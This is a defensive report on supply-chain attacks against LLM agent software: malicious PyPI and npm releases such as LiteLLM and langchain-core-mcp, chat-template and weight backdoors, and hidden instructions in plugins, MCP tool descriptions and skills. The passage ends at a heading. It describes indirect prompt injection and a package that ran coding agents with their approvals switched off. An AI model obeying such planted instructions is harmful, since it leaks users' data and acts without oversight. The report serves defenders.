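# Malicious LangChain packages and hidden instructions in third-party models: how they are found and assessed

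## What counts as a malicious AI component, and when its payload runs

A malicious AI component is a package, plugin or model file that someone deliberately made or altered to harm the people who use it. Its payload is the part that does the harm. This may be code that copies passwords to a stranger's server, or a few sentences that a language model will treat as instructions. Applications built on large language models are exposed to both kinds because their developers assemble them largely from parts that other people wrote. The packages come from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and the model files come from public download sites called model hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face.

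### How a LangChain application is put together

LangChain is an open-source framework for Python and JavaScript that lets developers connect models, databases and outside services without writing new connecting code for each one. Developers use it mainly to build agents, which are language models that can act through other software as well as answer questions. The company behind the framework, also called LangChain, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness" made up of the prompt, the tools and any other code around the model. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that searches the web or sends an email.

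The agent works in a loop, which LangChain describes in its notes on version 1. The program sends the conversation to the model, which either answers or names a tool and its inputs. If the model names a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model names no more tools. The program, not the model, connects to the mail server or the database, using whatever passwords its developer gave it.

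Several packages make up this program. The base package, langchain-core, contains the basic definitions of a message, a tool and a model that all the others share. According to LangChain, installing the main langchain package also installs langchain-core. Developers separately install integration packages, which connect the framework to outside models and services. For example, langchain-openai connects it to OpenAI's models, langchain-chroma to the Chroma database, and langchain-ollama to models running on the developer's own machine. LangChain says it has more than 1,000 integrations. Another package, langchain-mcp-adapters, lets the framework use tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. Installing a package can also install others that it needs, so a developer who asks for three packages may end up with dozens, written by as many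 authors.

A customer-service assistant for a small shop might need a key for the model provider, a password for the order database and a token for sending mail. Developers commonly keep such secrets in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any code running inside the program can read all of them, so even a package meant only to format dates can read the mail token.

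In March 2026 a criminal group uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that gives applications a single interface to many model providers. Researchers at Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), said the group chose LiteLLM because a library between an application and its providers often has access to keys, environment variables and other sensitive settings. Sonatype sells protection against such attacks, but its claim about access follows from how the software is built. LangChain advises developers to assume that any credential may be used in every way its permissions allow. It wrote this advice with models' mistakes in mind, but the advice applies at least as well to hostile code.

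### What people mean by a "LangChain plugin"

People usually use "LangChain plugin" to mean an integration package, but they also use it for single tools and sometimes for anything with "langchain" in its title. An integration package's name is weak evidence of who made it. In *Publish an integration*, LangChain tells outside developers to publish under their own accounts, with names of the form "langchain-yourservice", and explains that its own team maintains only a small set of integrations. Some genuine packages, such as databricks-langchain, don't follow this pattern.

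A place in LangChain's public list of integrations adds limited reassurance that a package is safe. A maintainer looks at each request, and a package with 50,000 monthly downloads can get a full guide on LangChain's site. The published grounds for rejecting a request concern download numbers, failed automatic checks, broken examples and documentation quality, but do not include a security review of the package's code.

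The documented case that uses LangChain's name most directly is an imitation package, langchain-core-mcp. Amazon's scanning service reported in *MAL-2026-5318* (2026), an entry in OSV's public advisory database, that the package was a credential stealer that copied the description of the real langchain-core. Three web searches and one news search late in 2026 found no report of a backdoor in an official LangChain package, but they covered little from the weeks after mid-October and could find only what someone had noticed and published. Readers who need a current answer can check the advisories that LangChain posts under the Security tab of each of its code repositories.

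Official packages have also had security flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain package* includes a 2024 error that let attackers insert their own commands into database queries. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph package* includes unsafe loading of saved data in LangGraph, the lower-level framework that LangChain's agents run on. These flaws were honest mistakes, so they should be distinguished from malicious code.

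### Malicious, vulnerable, or attacked from outside

A vulnerable component is an honestly made one with a flaw that an attacker can use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or set off by accident. A malicious component differs in intent, and it calls for a different response. When a package is vulnerable, as some versions of langchain-core are to CVE-2025-68664, the owner upgrades it and checks whether an attacker could have reached the flaw in the application. When a package is malicious, the harm may be complete before anyone reads the advisory. In its standard warning, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2026-2509* (2026), GitHub tells owners to treat any computer that had the package as fully compromised,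 to replace its secrets from a different machine, and not to assume that removing the package will clean it.

PyPI (2026), in its report on the LiteLLM attack, distinguishes two ways that malicious packages reach victims. Attackers usually publish a new package under a misleading name, but they can also insert malware into a package people already trust. Checking the spelling of a package's name helps only against the first.

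Packages labelled "malicious" also vary in how harmful they are. OSV's *MAL-2025-192699* (2025) is titled "Malicious code in lanchain-openai", but the person who reported this misspelled package classified it as a probable penetration test, meaning that someone was probing for weaknesses and was unlikely to cause harm. The package's only purpose was to send out basic information about the host computer. It should still be removed, but it is weak evidence of a campaign against LangChain's users.

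An application can follow an attacker's instructions even when every component is exactly what its author published. For example, if the shop's assistant can read web pages, a supplier's page could contain a hidden line telling AI systems to forward the latest customer email. The model receives the page in the same stream of text as its real instructions and may follow the hidden line. Inspecting the shop's packages would not reveal the line, because it is on the supplier's page. This is prompt injection, in which text reaches a model as an instruction that neither the operator nor the user meant to give. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a page, document or email. They distinguish the attacker who plants such text from one who tampers with packages, plugins or model files. Against tampering, they list signed files and dependency scanning.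 Against planted text, they list filtering what the application retrieves and limiting its permissions.

One incident can involve more than one of these categories. LangSmith, LangChain's companion service, lets people share prompts publicly, and a shared prompt can contain settings and stored objects that change how a program runs. Older versions of the LangSmith software fetched strangers' prompts without distinguishing them from the organisation's own. This made the software vulnerable, and a prompt written to exploit it would be malicious. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* advises organisations to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and to review them as they would code.

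### What a model download contains

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. The file format used to save them determines whether the file can do more than store numbers.

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects to disk, and for years it was the usual format for model weights. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call a function by name. These calls normally recreate tables of numbers, but in a malicious file they can start another program, and loading the file is enough to trigger them. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as a safer replacement, stores a short description of each block of numbers followed by the numbers, with no steps to run. This protects only the weights file. The same download may include Python scripts, which can run if the user allows it, and a safe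 format doesn't affect how the model was trained to behave.

GGUF is a single-file format for running models locally. It holds the weights, the settings and usually the chat template. Most people who use it download quantised models, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on modest hardware. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. They note that model developers typically release only the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF versions. Companies therefore often run a file converted by someone who had no part in making the model.

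The chat template, the least familiar item, is a small program that turns a conversation into the single continuous text a model reads. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's questions and the model's replies. The template joins these messages and inserts markers to show where each speaker begins. Different model families use different markers, and a model performs worse with the wrong ones, so the template ships with the model. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because a modern template must also arrange tool descriptions and handle other special cases. The template runs on every call to the model. In a GGUF file, it is stored inside the binary, so reading it requires a tool that prints it out.

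### Four moments at which a payload can act

A check can find a payload only if it looks where the payload is. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states this as a theorem about a seven-layer model of agent software, in which a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem depends on how Chu defines the layers. The practical lesson is easier to accept, and sorting payloads by the event that triggers them makes it clear.

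A payload can run as early as installation or the next start of Python. An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. Python has startup hooks, files that it runs each time it starts, even if no program uses the packages that put them there. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, compared the two malicious LiteLLM releases. Version 1.82.8 had its payload in a startup hook, so installing the package was enough, whereas the payload in 1.82.7 ran only after a program imported the package. Seven months later, Microsoft researchers described the same startup-hook method in another LiteLLM release in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026).

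In an invented example, a developer installs "langchain-invoice-reader" but never uses it. The next morning she runs an unrelated script, and the hook copies her cloud keys when Python starts. Inspecting the package's files before installation could have caught this, as could searching a public database for its name and version, if someone had already reported it. A review of her own code would find nothing, because her code never mentions the package.

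Other payloads run when a program loads a model. For example, an analyst might download a pickle file containing a model that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Loading the file opens a connection to an attacker's computer, and the model then sorts reviews normally. The firm should either scan such files with a tool that reads their instructions without executing them, or accept only safetensors files. Scanning the installed packages would not help, because the software that loads the file is legitimate and works as designed.

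A payload in the chat template can act on each prompt. For example, whenever a user's message mentions printers, a GGUF model's template could add an instruction to recommend one supplier. The instruction reaches the model as if the operator had written it. A filter on user messages misses it because the template adds it after the user has finished writing. A virus scanner has little to detect because the template only assembles text, as templates normally do. Finding the payload requires reading the template or comparing it with the one the model's original maker published.

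Ordinary quality tests are weak here too. Fogel and colleagues built such templates for eighteen models and found that factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger phrase was present, with no measurable loss when it was absent. Several of the researchers work for Pillar Security, an AI security company. Because they tested templates they had made themselves, the experiment shows that the method works but not how often anyone uses it. A template can also do harm in a more conventional way, by running program code on the host computer. The researchers cite CVE-2024-34359, a flaw in the llama-cpp-python library that allowed this. Fixing the library stops the code from running but does not affect hidden instructions.

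The last possibility is a trigger that someone trained into the weights. For example, a hypothetical coding model writes sound programs until a certain company's name appears in the file, and then it leaves out a password check. A phrase triggers the payload, as in the printer example, but a template's rule is a readable line, while the trained-in rule is spread over millions of numbers and no file scanner can pick it out. Replacing the template or converting the weights to safetensors would not remove it. The remaining checks are testing the model's behaviour and analysing its weights, and behavioural testing is difficult because the tester does not know which phrase to try.

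## Checking packages that imitate or hijack agent frameworks

Malicious code in a package sits in files that a reviewer can open, unlike a trigger trained into a model's weights. The signs to look for depend on whether the package is an imitation or a hijacked original. An imitation cannot come from the real project's account, so checking the publisher may be enough. A hijacked package has the right name and publisher, so the reviewer can find the problem only in the released files, the build records or what the code does when it runs.

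### An imitation: langchain-core-mcp

The name langchain-core-mcp combines the name of LangChain's base package with the initials of the Model Context Protocol. LangChain's real package for that protocol is langchain-mcp-adapters. Amazon's scanning service found that the imitation used a copied description and listed LangChain's real code repository as its own (OSV, *Malicious code in langchain-core-mcp (PyPI)*, 2026). Anyone who followed that link to check the package would have read genuine LangChain code.

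The package installed two startup hooks, one named after the real langchain-core, and their author had deliberately made the code unreadable. When Python next started, a hook downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run a JavaScript file of more than five megabytes that came with the package. A Python connector has no obvious reason to download a second language runtime, so the download is a useful warning sign even for a reviewer who can't read the JavaScript.

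A researcher who reports under the name kam193 found that the JavaScript collected API keys, package registry credentials, and cryptocurrency and password-manager data. It also queried online services for more secrets and tried to publish infected packages using the stolen credentials. It appeared to contain a threat to erase the user's data if it found an invalid GitHub token, and kam193 advised caution in cleaning up.

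The two reports to OSV describe the same method and list the same affected versions, 1.4.2 and 1.4.3, but neither gives the number of victims. kam193 labelled the package "compromised", which normally means someone hijacked a legitimate project. The copied description and the link to another project's repository fit Amazon's account of an imitation better. kam193 also thought the package was related to Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign the security company Aikido discovered in May 2026. According to LiteLLM, its attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the model company Mistral's Python library.

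### LiteLLM in March: a stolen publishing token

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that many projects run automatically on their own code. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attackers from Trivy through npm and another security vendor's tools to PyPI.

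In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's developers said they believed the compromise started with Trivy, which their release system ran. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the Trivy attack exposed an API token, a long-lived credential that lets a program publish packages. The attackers could therefore upload files to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that they uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

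Researchers at the company FutureSearch noticed the attack at 11:48, about an hour after the second upload, when one of their systems crashed. The attackers had made a mistake in 1.82.8's startup hook that caused processes to keep starting more processes. Within hours, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the security researcher Rami McCarthy had published a description of the hook and the internet address that received the stolen data.

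The attackers also tried to hide the warning. Integrity360 reports that at 12:44 they used automated accounts to flood the GitHub discussion of the attack with spam, then closed it as "not planned" from a maintainer's account. A developer who checked the project's issue list that afternoon could easily have mistaken the closed report for a false alarm.

Datadog found that the malware gathered environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), cloud and database credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from automated build systems. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. It also installed a program that repeatedly checked for more code from the attackers to run. If the malware found suitable credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, it could spread to those machines.

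In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. Both firms sell information about threats, and an organisation's presence in the archive doesn't show how far anyone got into its systems.

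Published accounts disagree about when the March malware ran. PyPI wrote that it ran on install. Datadog's researchers, HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and the Endor Labs researchers cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* all support Willison's account, in which the malware in version 1.82.7 ran on import and the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. Datadog and HiddenLayer also found that the trigger in 1.82.7 was importing LiteLLM's proxy module, which runs as a server between applications and model providers. Version 1.82.8 contained the same altered module and a startup hook.

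Neither version needed an install script. PyPI's wording is nearly accurate for 1.82.8, because an automated build usually starts Python again soon after installing a package. It is misleading for 1.82.7, which could be installed for weeks without the payload running.

### LiteLLM in October: a hijacked release system

After March, LiteLLM's developers overhauled how they published software. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections, including signed container images, a private repository for releases and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. The project also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI arrangement that gives a build service a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent publishing token to steal.

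On 21 October the attackers used the new system itself to release the malicious version 1.107.0, which LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published". The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's analysis of how this happened. On 27 May someone put a file in a public repository that contained the master key for an experimental LiteLLM service. The team spotted the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

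On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the service and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The token gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's repositories, where they ran automated jobs that extracted similar tokens from two engineers. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before* (Zanki, 2026), from the security company Socket, reports the same jobs, and the timing it gives matches LiteLLM's account. Earlier in the week of the release, the team had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could publish together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

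Early reports by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator give a different origin for the tokens, repeating LiteLLM's initial suspicion that they had leaked through the logs of an internal system. The project later said some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and it now treats its 23 October analysis as the definitive account.

Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, which does not say what alerted them. Anyone who looked could see two warning signs. The packages contained three extra files that made Python run the payload at startup. Help Net Security also reports that the build records for the project's container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub contained no malware.

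This payload searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, saved browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the model provider keys stored in the LiteLLM proxy's database. Socket cautioned that the code shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they succeeded in any particular deployment. Wiz, a cloud security company, provided the best evidence of actual theft. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, its researchers saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking which AI models those credentials gave access to.

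### Microsoft's agent-framework in November

Like LangChain, Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, through Microsoft's genuine PyPI account. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket caught them and published analyses. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* credits the discovery to a fourth group, OpenSourceMalware. It isn't clear who found them first, but several teams described the same code.

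Users had little reason for suspicion because both versions still installed Microsoft's genuine core package and the framework worked normally. The visible sign was again a startup hook. Version 1.26.1 also altered a file that Python reads when a program imports the framework. In 1.26.2, the attacker restored Microsoft's original file and moved the hook to a new 23-byte file that only loaded the stealer from a neighbouring file.

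The stealer copied environment variables and credential files, and read the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested short-lived tokens from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service. Cloud and build services often issue such tokens to software running on their machines so that developers don't have to store passwords there. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) lists GitHub Actions tokens among the targets of both versions, but Help Net Security reports that the attacker added the request for them in 1.26.2. StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service had issued a token.

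How the attacker got publishing rights remains uncertain, and the security companies' reports do not explain it, according to Help Net Security. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, citing The Register, attributes this to unauthorised access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private while it investigated. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the agent-framework repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

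### How PyPI removes a malicious release

PyPI relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. Its users add 700 to 800 new projects a day, and security researchers scan the uploads and report problems through a priority channel. Since 2024 every project page has also had a button for reporting malware, through which PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March. PyPI staff can quarantine a reported project, which prevents anyone from installing it during the investigation. Reports from a pool of trusted reporters count for more and can trigger quarantine automatically.

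| Malicious release | First known detection | Time from upload to quarantine or removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | 1 h 9 min after the first upload | 2 h 32 min | Integrity360; PyPI |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, 21 October | Within 6 min | 1 h 44 min (11:39 to 13:23 UTC) | TecnoAndroid; Help Net Security |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, 17 November | Not published | 31 min | TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* |
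| agent-framework 1.26.2, 17 November | Not published | About 8 min | TechRadar |

LiteLLM's developers said the March packages were live for about 40 minutes, much less than PyPI's figure. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI took the files down, and by its timeline the first report arrived only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. LiteLLM told users to check any installation made before 16:00 UTC, by which time the project and PyPI had deleted the packages. For October, Wiz puts the quarantine at 13:20, three minutes earlier than the time in the table.

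Malicious releases were not always removed soon after they were detected. In October the malicious release stayed available for more than an hour and a half after the first companies spotted it. Automatic quarantine also takes time because it depends on someone making a report. Three days after the March attack, the same attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, a telephone-service library. Trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. All these releases were still available for far less than the three days that PyPI suggests waiting before installing a new release.

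Quarantine also has limits. The agent-framework attacker uploaded version 1.26.2 two minutes after PyPI quarantined 1.26.1. PyPI has no control over copies elsewhere, and some of LiteLLM's malicious container images remained available until 14:20 on 21 October, almost an hour after the package had gone. Quarantine also doesn't remove the package from computers that have already installed it.

### Inspecting a package before installing it

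A reviewer should inspect the exact file that the application will install. Most Python packages come as "wheels", which are zip archives that anyone can download and open without running their code. The reviewer can then record the file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, in a lock file, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that a plain list of package names and versions does not provide this protection.

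A lock file last updated before the malicious versions of agent-framework were released would have kept users on version 1.26.0, the last clean release. LiteLLM's official container image similarly escaped the March attack because its developers had pinned the version of each package it used. IT-Administrator says that lock files would not have protected agent-framework's users, but that holds only for lock files created or updated while the malicious versions were available, which would have recorded the malicious versions' checksums.

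#### Name and publisher

The quickest check is to find the package's exact name in the framework's documentation, then see whether the expected account published it on PyPI. A package is suspicious if it lists LangChain's repository as its own but someone else's account published it. An unfamiliar account alone isn't grounds for suspicion, because LangChain asks outside developers to publish integrations under their own accounts.

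This check could have caught langchain-core-mcp if the reviewer started from LangChain's documentation. A reviewer who started from the package's own page would have found a familiar description and a link to the real project. The check would have missed the malicious releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework, which came from the projects' genuine accounts.

#### The registry file against the source repository

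Next, the reviewer compares the downloaded package with the source code for the same version and looks for files that exist only in the package. Some will be harmless, because packaging tools add descriptive files, but extra program code needs an explanation.

LiteLLM's developers used this method after the March attack. They computed checksums for 20 earlier PyPI releases, searched the releases for known signs of the attack and compared them with the matching source code. All 20 passed. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, a separate company, Veria Labs, reviewed the results.

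Comparing the packages with their official source code would have exposed both attacks on LiteLLM. Endor Labs found that the March payload was on PyPI but not on GitHub, and in October the three startup files were missing from the official source. The comparison would also have exposed langchain-core-mcp, which contained a five-megabyte JavaScript stealer that is not in LangChain's repository. Reviewers need to find the official repository independently, however, because the build records in October led to "Berri-AI/litellm", which held the attacker's version.

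Once Microsoft closed the agent-framework repository, reviewers could no longer compare the package with the code there. They could still have compared version 1.26.1 with 1.26.0 and found the new startup hook. This works for any package with a trustworthy earlier release, although in a large update the important change may be hard to spot among hundreds of legitimate ones.

Compiled code is harder to compare because a reviewer can't match it line by line with the source. The method fails if an attacker puts the payload in the source repository itself. The October attacker had enough access to do this but altered only the release.

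#### Startup hooks and install scripts

Reviewers should check startup hooks and npm install scripts separately. In a Python package, startup hooks can be in files ending in ".pth" or in a file called "sitecustomize.py". Python packages distributed as source code, rather than as wheels, can also run code during the build.

Searching for these files would have flagged langchain-core-mcp, LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, and both malicious versions of agent-framework, but missed LiteLLM 1.82.7, whose payload was in an ordinary module. The malicious telnyx releases also ran only when a program imported them.

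Setuptools, one of Python's standard packaging tools, installs a startup hook for legitimate reasons, so a hook alone is not proof of malice. The reviewer needs to read the hook and any file it loads, because the 23-byte hook in agent-framework would have looked trivial on its own. If the code is unreadable, the package's author should explain why before anyone installs it.

On a computer that may already have the package, the reviewer should look for these files without starting Python. Several guides overlook this. For example, ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* recommends using pip, Python's package installer, to check which version is present. Pip is itself a Python program, so running it would run the stealer again. StepSecurity advises isolating the machine before running Python or pip. The reviewer can look for the hooks in the computer's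 file browser, although LiteLLM's developers warn that the absence of the files they list does not prove a machine is clean.

#### Publishing attestations

An attestation is a signed statement that links a file to the repository and automated process that published it. PyPI offers attestations through Trusted Publishers, and users can check them to see whether a release came through the project's normal process. If a project's releases usually have attestations but the newest lacks one, someone may have uploaded it by another route.

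This check would probably not have caught the March attack, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only afterward and a release without an attestation would have looked normal. The same direct upload would have stood out a few months later.

In October, checking only that the signature was valid would not have caught the malicious release, because LiteLLM's real system had signed it. The reviewer would have had to read the repository name in the signed records and notice the extra hyphen. Help Net Security describes the wrong name in the records for the container image, but it is unclear whether the PyPI attestation also contained it. The accounts of the agent-framework attack do not mention attestations.

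A valid attestation is weak evidence that an unfamiliar package is genuine, because the person behind an imitation can get one for their own repository. The attestation would at least identify that repository, which a reviewer could compare with the one listed on the package's page.

#### A run in an isolated machine

Finally, the reviewer can install the package on a disposable computer or virtual machine that holds no real credentials and has no access to the organisation's network. The reviewer should record which files the package creates, which processes it starts and which internet addresses it tries to reach. Fake passwords and keys placed on the machine can show what a stealer collects. The reviewer should then start Python, import the package's main modules and use the features the application needs.

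Starting Python with LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed would have reproduced the crash that alerted FutureSearch. The same test could have shown langchain-core-mcp downloading Bun, LiteLLM 1.107.0 contacting an unfamiliar address, and agent-framework requesting cloud tokens. Blocking internet access would have prevented the Bun download, so the test needs to record failed connection attempts as well as successful ones. For LiteLLM 1.82.7, the tester would have had to import the proxy module, so a test that used LiteLLM only to send a question to a model might have found nothing.

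Some payloads also behave differently when tested. kam193 found code in langchain-core-mcp that checked whether it was running in an isolated environment. LiteLLM 1.107.0 included a second component that regularly checked a file on GitHub for the location of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket checked it on 21 October, so a test that day could have revealed the repeated requests but not what the attacker might send later. An unexplained startup hook or a mismatch with the source code should still count against a package even if a test run shows nothing suspicious.

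## Checking agent plugins, skills and tool servers for hidden instructions

An agent plugin is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability. Unlike an ordinary package, it contains text that the model reads, such as a description of what the plugin does or instructions for using it. The model may act on any of that text, so the payload can be a paragraph of plain English, which a reviewer who checks only the code can miss. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious plugin can act through the agent's logged-in sessions without exploiting any software flaw.

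### What the model reads

An agent skill is a folder containing a main instruction file, SKILL.md, and usually scripts and reference files. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts each session by reading a short header in SKILL.md with the skill's name and description. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the rest of the file as guidance and runs any scripts it calls for. An attacker can hide instructions in the file, hide code in the scripts, or split the attack between them so that neither looks malicious alone.

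An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It sends the agent a list of each tool's name, description and inputs, and the model chooses tools from that list. A malicious calendar server's description of its "add event" tool could include an instruction to copy the user's latest emails into the event's notes. The instruction would be in the description, while the server's code would contain only an ordinary calendar function.

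A server can also pass strangers' text to an agent. OSV's *MAL-2026-10747* (2026) reports that Amazon's scanner found this in the npm package sensorium-mcp. The package started two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with their approval checks switched off, then passed them Telegram messages as prompts. Anyone who could send those messages could direct the agents to act without approval.

### ClawHub: 341 malicious skills

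OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own device, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. In February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub were malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 with the help of an OpenClaw assistant, and Koi says he confirmed every finding himself. Koi does not describe the criteria for the first pass, so it is hard to tell how many malicious skills the audit missed.

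Koi attributed 335 of the skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. They looked professional, but each had a "Prerequisites" section that told users to download a program or paste a command. Following those directions installed a credential stealer. Three more skills used a fake login tool in much the same way. By a count of Koi's list, 338 skills relied on written instructions to fetch malware from elsewhere, and the other three contained harmful code themselves. Two of these were working search tools for the betting site Polymarket, with a backdoor in the middle of the search code. The third was a weather tool that sent the assistant's configuration file to an outside address.

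A scanner that examined only code would have found little in the 338, because the malware was on other websites. The directions worked on people as well as models. The researcher Paul McCarty, whose findings appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026), compared them to scams in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command. Guo and colleagues describe the same trick as a way to get the agent to install the program.

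Koi sells protection against such software, but others confirmed the campaign. McCarty separately found 386 malicious skills that used a server address on Koi's list, and the Chinese security company Antiy published its own analysis, *ClawHavoc*. By 16 February Koi had more than doubled its count, to 824 among more than 10,700 skills, though the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. These totals don't show how many attackers there were. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 81% came from two accounts.

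### MemTensor: malware that received the user's prompts

MemOS is an open-source memory system that lets agents recall earlier conversations. Its maker, MemTensor, publishes a plugin that connects it to OpenClaw. On 23 September 2026 the security companies Aikido, SafeDep, Socket and StepSecurity reported malicious releases of this plugin and of MemoryOS, the project's Python package. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the affected versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin and 2.0.34 of the Python package.

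The plugin looks up relevant memories before the agent processes a prompt, so it has a legitimate reason to see what the user types. The attacker added a hidden program that ran when OpenClaw's gateway (its background service) started and at each memory recall. StepSecurity found that the plugin gave this program the computer's environment variables and, during a recall, the text of the user's prompt. The program also searched for cloud, code-hosting and package registry credentials. In the Python package, the program ran on import.

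This credential stealer could also receive passwords typed into a chat, while most find only what is stored on the machine. SC Media reports that users should assume the attacker has any secret they included in a prompt while a malicious version was installed. Developers should also check their own packages for releases they did not make, because the malware contained templates for copying itself into other projects.

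SafeDep concluded that the attacker had changed MemTensor's automated release process to leak the publishing tokens. In its first-hand report, Zanki's *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Socket noted that the malicious npm releases came from the usual account but lacked the source-code reference that the project's normal process adds. The two findings are compatible, since a stolen token lets an attacker publish as its owner.

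Reading the plugin's descriptions would not have exposed this attack, because the payload was program code. Checking a single version would not have been enough either, because versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. A reviewer could have approved one of them and received malware in the next update.

### Poisoned examples in a skill's documentation

Hidden instructions can take the form of examples as well as commands. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested skills whose documentation had harmful content in its code examples and configuration templates. Coding agents tend to copy such examples into their own work and run the result. The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand, used a model to expand the set to 1,070, and tried all of them on eight combinations of agent and model.

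Between 2.3% and 27.1% of the payloads ran, depending on the combination of agent and model. Also counting cases where the agent wrote the harmful code without running it raised the range to between 11.6% and 33.5%. With Claude Code and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of the plainly worded malicious commands ran, but 2.3% of the poisoned examples did. GLM-4.7 ran 2.4% of the payloads in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which at the time relied on the model to avoid harmful commands.

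These rates apply only after an agent has loaded a malicious skill, so they do not measure how often users would encounter one. In two of the eight combinations, more than 60% of the runs ended in technical errors, which probably makes their rates too low. The developers of each of the four agents confirmed one security issue, and two of the issues led to fixes. OpenHands added a warning to its agent's standing instructions that repository content is untrusted, and the agent then refused the three attacks that had previously run.

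Only one of the 1,070 payloads ran with all three models tested in Claude Code. It was a nine-line script that changed the Python installer's settings to add the attacker's package source, and each model treated it as routine setup. Reviewers should therefore read configuration templates as closely as scripts and look up any unfamiliar package source they contain.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

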